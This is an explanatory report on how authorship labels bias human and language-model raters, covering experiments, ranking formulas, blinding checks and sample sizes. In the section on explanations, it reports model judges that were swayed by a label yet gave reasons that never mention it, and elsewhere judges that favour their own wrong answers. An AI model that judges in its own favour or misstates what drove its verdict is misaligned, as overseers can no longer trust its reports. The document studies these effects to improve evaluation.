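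The medical study also labelled answers only with the names of the models that wrote them. If a judge already favoured its own answer for its style or content, a correct label may have added little to that preference. Putting the judge's name on a rival's answer would show whether the name itself has an effect. In real use, a model may also be lenient towards its own earlier actions, which the layout of a conversation can identify as its own without a label.

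The medical rankings were at least as biased with the names hidden as with them shown, so anonymity alone can't solve the problem there. If judges favour their own style, having an unrelated model rewrite all eight answers should considerably reduce the 1.24-position bias. If they favour answers that match their own medical opinions, rewriting would change little, and the remedy would be to use models from several companies, or physicians, as judges.

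## Model judges shown a human author's name, expertise or nationality

An authorship label can also give a human author's name, qualifications or nationality, and such details can strongly influence human reviewers. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) asked researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and his former student Sabiou Inoua. Reviewers saw Smith's name alone, Inoua's name alone or no name. *Pandora's Box*, an article about the experiment, reports that 821 of the 3,300 people invited agreed to take part, and that Smith had 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42.

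| Name shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 38.5% | 23% |
| None | 30.7% | 48% |
| Inoua (little known) | 28.5% | 65% |

Showing Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points compared with showing no name, and showing Inoua's raised it by 17. The two men wrote the paper together, so there was no need for false names.

People who agree to review a laureate's paper may already admire him. The researchers therefore randomly gave one of the three versions to each person who had agreed without seeing a name. The version with Smith's name got the highest marks. But the study used a single paper whose authors differed extremely in fame, so most names probably matter much less.

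### Models as peer reviewers

*Prestige over merit* (2025) tested language models as journal editors and reviewers, randomly assigning each manuscript's author an institution, gender and race. The models were significantly more likely to reject the same paper when its author came from a low-prestige institution, although they rated its quality only modestly lower. A small difference in ratings can have this effect if many papers are close to the cutoff for acceptance.

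Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, had four models score abstracts from five fields on a 1-to-5 scale for each of ten criteria. In two experiments, the models scored 500 abstracts with only the first author's name, then again with an invented CV that made the author look either distinguished or undistinguished. In a third, they scored 1,000 abstracts with no name, then with the name of a famous researcher in the field.

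| Change in scores | Strong CV | Weak CV | Famous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Moderate rise | Not significant | Moderate rise |
| Llama 3 70B | Largest rise | Fall | Large rise in most fields |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Not significant | Among the largest falls | Moderate rise |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not significant | Among the largest falls | Consistent rise |

Sajeva and Merialdo distinguish two faults in model judges. A judge lacks robustness if adding information that is new to the model, such as an invented CV, changes its scores. It is biased if it recognises a famous name and relies on what it learned about that person in training. This bias is harder to notice because a name alone looks harmless and its effect depends on the model's training.

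The experiments don't fully separate the two faults. A judge might change its scores after reading a CV because the CV is impressive, or because any extra page of text changes its scores. Adding an unrelated text of the same length would distinguish these explanations, as a placebo label does for a source line. The famous names also need a comparison with unknown names, since a model might score an abstract higher with any human author's name than with none.

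A model may have some idea of who wrote an abstract even without a name. Gloire and Mitra (2026) report in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* that models can narrow the likely authors to a small group from the title and abstract alone, even for papers published after the models' training.

The way Sajeva and Merialdo selected abstracts also makes their results harder to interpret. Because many abstracts already had the maximum score on several criteria, the researchers looked for rises among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and for falls among the highest-scoring tenth. If they chose these groups by their first scores, the low scores would tend to rise and the high ones to fall after any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one. This is regression to the mean, which happens because extreme scores are often partly due to chance. The models gave identical scores when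 the researchers repeated the same prompt, but that doesn't show how much an irrelevant change to the prompt would alter the scores.

This could also explain why weak CVs seemed to have the most consistent effect, since an abstract scored near the maximum has far more room to fall than to rise. Comparing each abstract's score with the strong CV to its score with the weak CV would avoid the problem, because the initial score would no longer matter. Sajeva and Merialdo have published all their scores, so anyone could make this comparison.

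They also conclude that author information affected the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, the least, perhaps because it contains less information about researchers and institutions. The results with weak CVs fit that conclusion, but strong CVs affected Mixtral and Claude less than Llama.

### Expert, human, language model or unknown

Other experiments used labels that described only the kind of author. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two human-written texts, either answers to a factual question or short stories. A line after the texts attributed each one to "a human author", "a human expert in the field", "a large language model" or "an unknown source".

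Each model judged 100 pairs of answers and 100 pairs of stories, then judged them again with the labels swapped. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose a text when it had the first label than when it had the second.

| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | Gemini, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert over unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
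| Human over unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human over language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model over unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

From these figures, Marioriyad and colleagues rank the labels in the order expert, human, language model, unknown. The evidence for both ends of this ranking is weak. Only GPT-4o was tested with the expert label, and only against "unknown", so no test compared an expert directly with an ordinary human. A difference of 5 verdicts in 100 between "language model" and "unknown" could be due to chance, even if no verdict changed in the opposite direction. But all four comparisons slightly favoured the language model, so that preference may well be real.

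Gemini preferred stories labeled "human" to those labeled "language model" by 22 points, and "language model" to "unknown" by 5. If each label had a fixed effect, "human" should beat "unknown" by well over 20 points, but the margin was only 6. The effect of a label therefore seems to depend on the label it is compared with.

The labels also affected how strongly Gemini favoured the story shown first. It chose that story 82% of the time when the labels were "human" and "unknown", but 56% when they were "language model" and "unknown", averaged over both ways of assigning the labels. The stories were the same, and the averaging cancels any preference for one label over the other. Comparing results before and after swapping the labels misses this kind of effect.

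Marioriyad and colleagues describe their measure as the share of verdicts that changed, but the figures are net differences. If 20 verdicts moved towards the human label and 4 moved away, the figure would be 16, although 24 had changed. The labels may therefore have changed more verdicts than the table shows.

The follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), tested six models. All six preferred stories labeled as human to those labeled as a language model's. The gap ranged from 7 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 45 points (Gemma 3 27B) and averaged about 22. For factual answers, the gap was only 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3 70B.

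Some other details about the author or text had a larger effect. On the stories, the six models preferred an "educated" author to an "uneducated" one by an average of 41 points, and a text from 2025 to one from 1950 by 28 points. Such details might help a judge that can't check a factual answer, since an explanation of genetics from 1950 is probably out of date. That doesn't justify choosing a story by its author's education, because the judge can read the whole story.

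### Stories by a human with AI

A judge may also be told that a person and an AI wrote a text together. For *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026) had ChatGPT write three children's stories in Italian in the style of Roald Dahl. Four models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B) each filled in a questionnaire 100 times for every story under every label, 3,600 in total.

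| Average rating | Human | Human and AI | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1–7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Exciting (1–7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could win a literary prize (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Should be taught in schools (1–5) | 4.21 | 3.90 | 3.64 |

Ratings for beauty and excitement were almost as high with the joint label as with the human one. Raj's human readers did not rate the label "using an AI model" similarly high, perhaps because it suggests a smaller human contribution than "collaboration" does.

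On literary value, stories with the joint label were rated about halfway between stories with the other two labels. This may be partly because the question about prizes asks for a prediction rather than a judgment of quality. A model could rate two stories as equally good and still predict that a jury would prefer the one by the human author. The lower prize rating for AI stories is therefore weaker evidence of bias than the lower rating for beauty.

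The models also rated the stories as more inclusive under the human label (4.08 out of 5) than under the AI label (3.83). But Rospocher and colleagues began that question with "Considering the stated authorship", which meant they were telling the models to use the label. When they asked yes-or-no questions about specific content, such as violence or body-shaming, the label made no substantial difference. A label may influence models less when they judge whether something is in the text than when they judge how good the text is.

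The experiment used only three stories, too few to show how the effect varies between them. It also had no unlabelled version, so it can't show whether the AI label lowered ratings or the human label raised them.

### Nationality, race and gender

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether an author's nationality affects how far models agree with a statement. OpenAI's o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral wrote statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine, and each model then rated its agreement with every statement. The prompts either gave no source or attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from France, China or the US, or another language model.

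AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, reports 192,000 ratings. When no source was named, the four models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on every topic. When a source was named, agreement dropped substantially and sometimes disappeared. Most models also agreed slightly less with a statement when it was attributed to another AI, which fits the AI penalty in the experiments by Sun and Nahar.

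All four models, including the Chinese model Deepseek, agreed less with statements attributed to "a person from China" than with the same statements attributed to "a person". Both labels describe a human, so the difference comes from the nationality. Deepseek's agreement fell by up to 75% on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, though the typical drop was smaller.

According to the press release, Deepseek's agreement fell because it predicted that a Chinese person would hold a different view. If so, its ratings may partly have measured how well the statement fitted its supposed author. That is still a serious fault in a judge, but it differs from a general bias against Chinese authors. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing statements that match the view a model predicts for a Chinese person with statements that contradict it. If the mismatch alone lowers agreement, agreement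 should fall only for the second group.

The models agreed closely when no source was given, but they had written all the statements themselves and may have written moderate ones that most models would accept. They might disagree more about texts by people with strong political views.

Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, examined whether disclosing AI use hurts some authors more than others. They gave 1,970 people the same human-written health article, with a photograph and biography that varied the author's race and gender. Half of the versions stated that AI tools had helped create the article. The others had only a line about when its statistics were updated, as a placebo label.

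People rated the article slightly lower when it disclosed AI assistance (p = 0.021). GPT-4o mini lowered its ratings by 0.11 points on a 7-point scale, and Qwen2.5 7B by 0.13. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.13 points above men. These differences largely disappeared with the disclosure. People's ratings showed no significant pattern of this kind.

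Cheong and colleagues conclude that the author's identity changed the effect of disclosure only in the models' ratings. But the human experiment could easily have missed an effect this small. Each combination of race and disclosure had about 330 people, so if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the experiment would detect a 0.14-point difference between two races' disclosure penalties only about one time in four.

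The models' preferences may also have had little to do with race or gender itself. Cheong and colleagues gave each author expertise related to their identity, such as inclusive healthcare in Black communities, to make the identity easier to notice. That expertise could reasonably affect a judgment of a health article. In the follow-up by Marioriyad and colleagues, the labels gave only the author's gender or ethnicity, and the six judges' choices shifted only slightly and in inconsistent directions.

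### Explanations that leave out the label

Marioriyad and colleagues also asked their judges for a short reason for each choice. In the 2025 study, the two judges gave 3,400 reasons, including those from a test of labels with dates. The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned a label. In the 2026 follow-up, no judge mentioned the human or language-model label in more than 2% of its reasons.

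An accurate explanation of a verdict needs to mention the label only if the label affected that verdict. GPT-4o's shift of 16 points on the stories means that the label decided at least 16 of its 200 verdicts, so accurate reasons would have mentioned it at least 8% of the time.

The prompt may have encouraged the judges to leave the labels out of their explanations. It told them to consider correctness and clarity, and, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment, they gave their reason after choosing. Asking for the reasoning first might reveal more, but not reliably. Marioriyad and colleagues cite research in which models followed hints planted in their prompts and rarely acknowledged them, even when they reasoned step by step.

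By contrast, some judges often mentioned the author's ethnicity but showed no clear preference. On the factual answers, ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's reasons and 25% of Gemma 3's, but their choices shifted by only 3 and 0 points, respectively. These are net figures, so some verdicts may have changed in both directions.

A developer who searched the explanations for mentions of the author would therefore miss the bias in GPT-4o's choices between stories, and would suspect Qwen3 of a racial preference that doesn't appear in its verdicts.

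AlphaGalileo recommends giving a model structured criteria, such as evidence and logic, to keep it focused on the content. This may help, but Sajeva and Merialdo included ten criteria in their prompt, and scores still changed when they added information about the author.

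## Choosing between blinded and open collection of preferences

Developers who collect preferences must decide whether to show raters who wrote each answer. Labels change ratings but don't always change rankings. Adding one term to the formula behind many leaderboards shows when a label will change the ranking.

### Labels in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise votes into a score for each author. Bhat and colleagues used it to rank 16 language models on advertising ideas. If θ is an author's score, the chance that author i beats author j depends only on the difference between their scores:

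P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Authors with equal scores each win half the time. The scores of Bhat's best and worst models were 0.45 apart, which gives the best model a 61% chance of beating the worst.

Now suppose that every answer carries a label, and that a label adds a fixed amount λ to the score of any answer it appears on. If author i's answer has label a and author j's has label b, then

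P(i beats j) = σ[(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (λ(a) − λ(b))]

If both answers have the same label, λ(a) − λ(b) is zero. A developer can therefore tell raters that AI wrote both answers without changing the ranking, however much the raters dislike AI.

When raters compare human-written text with AI-written text under true labels, those who favour human authors give the human-written text the same advantage in every vote.

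The effects of model names don't cancel either, because each model has its own label. If GPT-5's answers always appear under the name GPT-5, the votes determine only the sum of its score and its label term. More votes would measure that sum more precisely but wouldn't show how much of it comes from reputation. Separating the score from the label term requires some votes with hidden or false names.

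When raters score answers one at a time, each score includes any effect of the label, with no second label to cancel it out. If an AI label lowers every score by 0.2 points, the order of the answers stays the same but all the scores are too low. A developer who trains only on answers rated at least 4 out of 5 would then discard some that blinded raters would have rated 4 or higher.

The effect of a shared label can also fail to cancel out if it differs between the two answers. In Nahar's experiment on fallacies, an AI label preserved most of the gap between sound and flawed comments, while a human label removed more than two thirds of it. This evidence suggests that telling raters AI wrote both answers is fairly safe, but telling them humans wrote both could hide most of the difference between a careful author and a careless one.

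### The Queneau results in Elo points

Many leaderboards report scores on the scale of the Elo system, which chess players use. Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, a benchmark for video generators, convert Bradley–Terry scores to a scale of this kind. If p is the chance that one author beats another, their ratings differ by

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀[p/(1 − p)]

A 50% chance gives a difference of 0, and a 64% chance gives a difference of 100.

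In Haverals and Martin's experiment on Queneau's styles, people chose the AI-written passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time with true labels. The formula 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)), where p is that share, converts these results to a 37-point lead for the AI-written passages without labels and a 15-point deficit with true labels.

| Elo lead of the AI-written passages | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
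|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | +37 | −15 | +81 |
| 13 model judges | −4 | −149 | +101 |

True labels lowered the scores of AI-written passages by 52 points among human judges and 145 among model judges. By comparison, the highest and lowest of Bhat's 16 models are only 78 points apart.

The table also allows a check on the formula. True and swapped labels should move the lead equally far in opposite directions, so the average of the two labeled leads should equal the lead without labels. For people, the average is +33 and the lead without labels is +37, a good fit. For models, the average is −24 and the lead without labels is −4, a gap that could be due to chance.

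A developer could approximate a blind ranking from labelled votes by swapping the labels on half of the pairs and averaging the two results on the Elo scale. But hiding the labels is simpler than swapping them, which would deceive raters half the time and wouldn't remove label effects that differ between texts.

The conversion treats 30 different contests as one. If some were lopsided, the pooled shares understate how far labels moved the lead within each contest. The 52 points also come from a contest between a human and a model, so they don't estimate what any model would gain or lose on a leaderboard of only models.

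### When to hide the author

Blinded collection suits judgments of correctness. A rater who can check a proof or run code gains nothing from knowing who wrote it, and may check less carefully if they trust the named author.

A label is more useful to a rater who can't check the answer. Someone with no medical training has good reason to trust a doctor over an unknown source. But a model trained on that person's ratings can't gain the doctor's qualifications. At best it learns to write like a doctor, which could make its wrong answers more convincing. It is better to find raters who can check the answers and to hide the author's identity from them.

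Blinding also suits comparisons of models, because votes on named models can't separate a model's quality from the reputation of its name. That reputation rests largely on the company's earlier models, so the votes could be slow to reflect that a little-known company had caught up or that a famous one had fallen behind.

### When to show the author

Open collection suits a developer who wants to predict how users will receive an answer they know came from AI. Suppose a charity is deciding whether a chatbot or a volunteer should reply to people who have lost a relative. Readers who don't know the source might prefer the chatbot's replies. But people who write to the charity will know which one answered, and in Rubin's experiments people felt less supported by the same words when they attributed them to AI. The charity's forecast needs to include this label effect, so blinded ratings would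 give the wrong forecast.

This kind of forecast depends on showing raters the label that users will see. Raters who read "an expert AI model" may react differently from customers who read "automated reply". Attitudes to AI also change, so the forecast will need repeating.

Many companies now have a reason to make such forecasts, because Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires them to disclose some uses of AI. Its duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, except for some that a later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed, according to *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), an overview by the law firm Morgan Lewis. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, describes two of the duties. Companies must tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless this is obvious, and they must mark synthetic text, images, video and audio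 in a machine-readable format. FEDIL reports that fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), another law firm's summary. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes have no grace period. Usercentrics' *EU AI Act*, a software vendor's guide, mentions an exemption for AI-assisted content that a person reviews before publication.

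These rules affect ratings in different ways. A notice at the top of a chat window applies to every answer below it, so its effect should mostly cancel out when a developer compares two drafts from the same chatbot, but not when a company compares its chatbot with its human staff. A machine-readable mark is meant for software, and a person may never see it, but it could reveal the source to a model judge, a risk that Popov raises for journals that use AI to assess papers. If a publisher uses the exemption for human review, its readers may see no label, so ratings collected under an AI label would predict their reaction poorly.

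### Hiding the source and checking that it worked

Deleting the author's name is not enough to blind a rating, because an answer's source can also appear in its filename, metadata or text, such as when a model mentions its maker or calls itself an AI. Popov found that a filename alone can change a model judge's score. A developer can filter the text for the names of models and companies, as Chatbot Arena does.

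Khan (2026) took further steps to blind the judges in *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in which five models ranked one another's answers to 25 prompts. The models had to answer in plain text, and Khan removed model-specific formatting where possible. Khan labeled the answers "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on, in a new random order for each judge, and stored the key linking labels to models separately until the ranking was over.

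Khan acknowledges that requiring plain text may change how models express themselves. If a product normally shows tables and headings, raters who see plain text are also judging something users will never see. The developer of such a product should probably keep the formatting and measure whether it reveals the source.

Raters may guess whether an AI or a human wrote an answer, just as patients in medical trials may guess whether they received the real treatment. Medical researchers can measure how well blinding worked by asking participants to guess, with "I don't know" as an option. Most trials never check this, according to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*.

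*Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial, arranges the guesses in a table by group. A common measure, the Bang index, uses each row separately:

Bang index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group

The blinding index is 1 if everybody guesses correctly, 0 if guesses are random and −1 if everybody guesses wrongly. *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, a trial of chiropractic treatment, follows the convention that blinding has generally succeeded if the index is 0.30 or lower. The figures below are invented.

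| Guesses about the author | "AI" | "Human" | "I don't know" | Bang index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 raters of AI-written answers | 110 | 50 | 40 | 0.30 |
| 200 raters of human-written answers | 90 | 70 | 40 | −0.10 |

Much of the 0.30 comes from a general suspicion that everything is AI-written, rather than from recognising AI text, because raters also guessed "AI" more often than "human" for the human-written answers. The chiropractic trial describes a similar pattern, in which patients tend to believe they received the real treatment whichever treatment they got.

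The average of the two indices, 0.10 here, is a better measure of whether raters could tell the sources apart. It also roughly estimates how much of the label effect remains under blinding. If an "I don't know" counts as half a guess for each source, raters thought AI was the author 65% of the time for AI-written answers and 55% of the time for human-written ones. If their ratings change in proportion to what they believe, this difference of 10 percentage points means that 10% of the label effect remains, so a label effect of 0.4 points would bias the blind comparison by about 0.04 points.

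The same reasoning applies to Zhu's news summaries. Raters identified the human-written summary 57% of the time, so correct guesses exceeded wrong ones by 14 percentage points. That gap is well below the medical cutoff, but the label effect in this task was so large that 14% of it would be about 3 percentage points of the vote. With perfect blinding, the human summaries might have won about 42% of votes instead of 45%. This 3-point difference is probably an overestimate, because it treats every guess as a firm belief.

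An older measure, the James index, gives one figure for the whole study and counts "I don't know" as successful blinding, even when a rater has a hunch but doesn't want to be wrong. *A New Approach to Assess Blinding for Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Treatment* therefore collected further information from participants who first said they didn't know. A developer could ask raters who say "I don't know" for their best guess.

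Raters should guess who wrote the answers after their last rating, since asking them earlier makes them think about authorship. But their ratings may then influence their guesses. People tend to say that a human made their favourite picture, and they may do the same with answers. A high index could therefore mean that one author's answers were better rather than recognisable. Checking the guesses among answers with similar ratings would help separate these explanations.

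With several models, the developer can ask raters to pick the maker from a list and compare their success with chance.

After collecting the blind ratings, the developer should show some of the same answers to a separate group of raters with labels, half of them true and half swapped. This estimates the label effect on the developer's own task, which is more useful than a figure from an experiment on French literature. The swapped labels deceive raters, so the developer should tell them afterwards what was false and why, and keep their ratings out of the training data.

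The developer can then publish the blind and open results side by side, since either one alone would mislead someone. For example, an assistant might lead a human expert by 30 Elo points when readers don't know who wrote each answer and trail by 20 when they do.

### How many ratings a label experiment needs

Label effects are often small compared with the differences between individual ratings, so experiments need many ratings to detect them. For two groups that see different labels, the number needed in each group is

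n = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

Here SD is the standard deviation of the ratings. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Popov used the same formula to plan his experiment, but with a 90% chance.

Sun's experiment on health answers found a label effect of about 0.13 points on a 5-point scale. With a standard deviation of 0.62, the formula gives

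n = 2 × 0.62² × 2.80² / 0.13² ≈ 357

The developer therefore needs about 360 independent ratings under each label. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

Independent ratings are hard to collect. In *WORLDJEN*, seven people cast all 2,696 votes, which are much weaker evidence of the public's taste than votes from 2,696 people would be. Suppose each rater scores 12 answers under one label, and scores from the same rater have a correlation of 0.3 because some raters are stricter than others. Each group then needs 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3 times as many ratings as it would if they were all independent, or about 1,550 from 130 people.

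If every rater instead scores six answers under each label, differences in how strict the raters are cancel out. On the same assumptions, about 250 ratings per label would be enough, and 42 people could supply them all. The saving is large, but raters who see both labels may work out what the experiment is about, so a developer who can afford more raters should show each person only one label.

Pairwise votes carry less information than scores. Detecting the fall from 55.3% to 47.8% among Haverals and Martin's human judges would take about 690 independent choices with labels and another 690 without them.

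All these figures are for the average effect on a fixed set of texts. Generalizing to new answers also requires more texts, because Popov found document-specific effects.

### What blinding can't remove

Even with perfect blinding, raters still see the text and may respond to features unrelated to its merits. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, model judges favoured their own medical answers by about 1.2 positions with the names hidden, although they were instructed not to infer who had written each answer.

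Length mattered about as much as authorship. Doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 positions when the researchers compared answers to the same question and adjusted for the judge, the writer and the order of presentation. Some of that rise may be deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete, but hiding the author doesn't correct for any undeserved part.

Rewriting a text can hide its recognisable style. Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. Models then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers looked at pairs where the judge had written the wrong one. They showed each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

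In the mildest version, another model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The table shows results for four judges that Mahbub and Feng added as a check.

| Judge | Picked the rival's correct answer, original wording | After two synonyms | Change in accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.3 points |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.3 points |
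| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.3 points |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.1 points |

The judges became a little better at rejecting their own wrong answers, but three of the four still chose them about two thirds of the time. The last column also includes pairs where the judge's own answer was right. For DeepSeek-V3, one of the five judges in the main experiment, accuracy on all pairs fell by 2.8 points, so the synonyms also made it reject some of its own correct answers.

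The synonyms do not seem to have worked just by making the answers worse. Thirty people hired by Mahbub and Feng compared 500 answers before and after the change and saw no difference in quality. Judges also changed their votes more when the altered answer was their own than when it was another model's.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms made judges less able to recognise their own work. The results for Mistral don't fit this conclusion well. Mistral gained the most, but it had correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the change, so that rate could not have fallen much.

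The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style completely by having the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words. This made judges choose their own wrong answers more often. When both answers sounded alike, the judges seem to have picked the one they agreed with, which was usually the mistake they had already made. Rewriting an answer without changing its meaning cannot hide from a judge whether it agrees with that answer.

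But a judge that agrees with its own mistake may not be favouring its own work. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with three of these judges, using other models' wrong answers as the baseline. Only Llama 4 Scout still favoured itself, by 6.5 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were slightly harsher on their own errors. Much of the apparent self-preference that the rewriting was meant to remove may therefore have come from judges misunderstanding the question. The repeat test didn't include DeepSeek-V3, one of the judges that most clearly favoured their own mistakes.

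Rewriting answers blinds raters only weakly, and they no longer judge the original text. With model judges, it is safer to keep models from judging their own answers and to combine verdicts from several companies' models. Mahbub and Feng recommend this exclusion and a majority vote. Human raters who recognise a style are harder to replace, so the blinding index is the main protection for human ratings.

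### Does human label bias reach models through training?

Zhu and colleagues warned that models might inherit people's label bias from preference data, and Haverals and Martin suspect that their model judges inherited it. Two different processes could be involved.

Author labels can affect preference data most directly by biasing raters' votes. For this to happen, raters would have to see or guess who wrote each text, and they would have to be comparing human text with AI text, since the effect of a label mostly cancels out when both texts share it. A developer whose raters compare two drafts from one model therefore has little reason to worry about this bias.

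Even when labels affect the votes, the model trained to predict those votes is usually given only the question and the answer. It therefore can't learn to mark down an answer for being labelled "AI-generated", as raters might. It can only learn which features of the text go with human authorship. In the survey of Quora and Stack Overflow answers, for example, the human answers were shorter on average, so votes cast under true labels would push a model towards writing shorter answers.

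Haverals and Martin mainly describe a less direct route, in which preference training teaches models to treat human judgment as the standard and to repeat the attitudes they expect users to hold. On this account, a label that mentions AI leads models to draw on the criticism of AI in their training text. This could happen even if every vote had been blind. It could also explain why the models were more biased than people, which simply copying people's bias would not.

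There is little evidence for either route. In the Queneau experiment, the models' bias remained when Haverals and Martin removed the randomness from the models' replies. This shows that the tendency is stable, but not which stage of training produced it. Haverals and Martin argue that preference training plays a role, but they don't test this.

Nahar's results are some evidence against the idea that models copy raters' bias. People were lenient towards bad arguments by humans, while models mostly marked down sound arguments with an AI label. A model that had absorbed raters' habits should make the same mistakes, although Nahar's participants may differ from the people who rate answers for AI companies. In Bo's experiments, models from 2026 no longer said they trusted human experts more than algorithms. Those models presumably went through preference training too, so such training doesn't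 always lead models to say they prefer humans.

A simpler explanation is that models learned the bias from what people have written about AI, before any rater voted. Testing the same model before and after preference training could distinguish the two explanations, if the earlier version can follow the judging instructions well enough to give usable verdicts. If the bias were already there, blinding the raters would still protect the preference data, but it wouldn't produce an unbiased judge.
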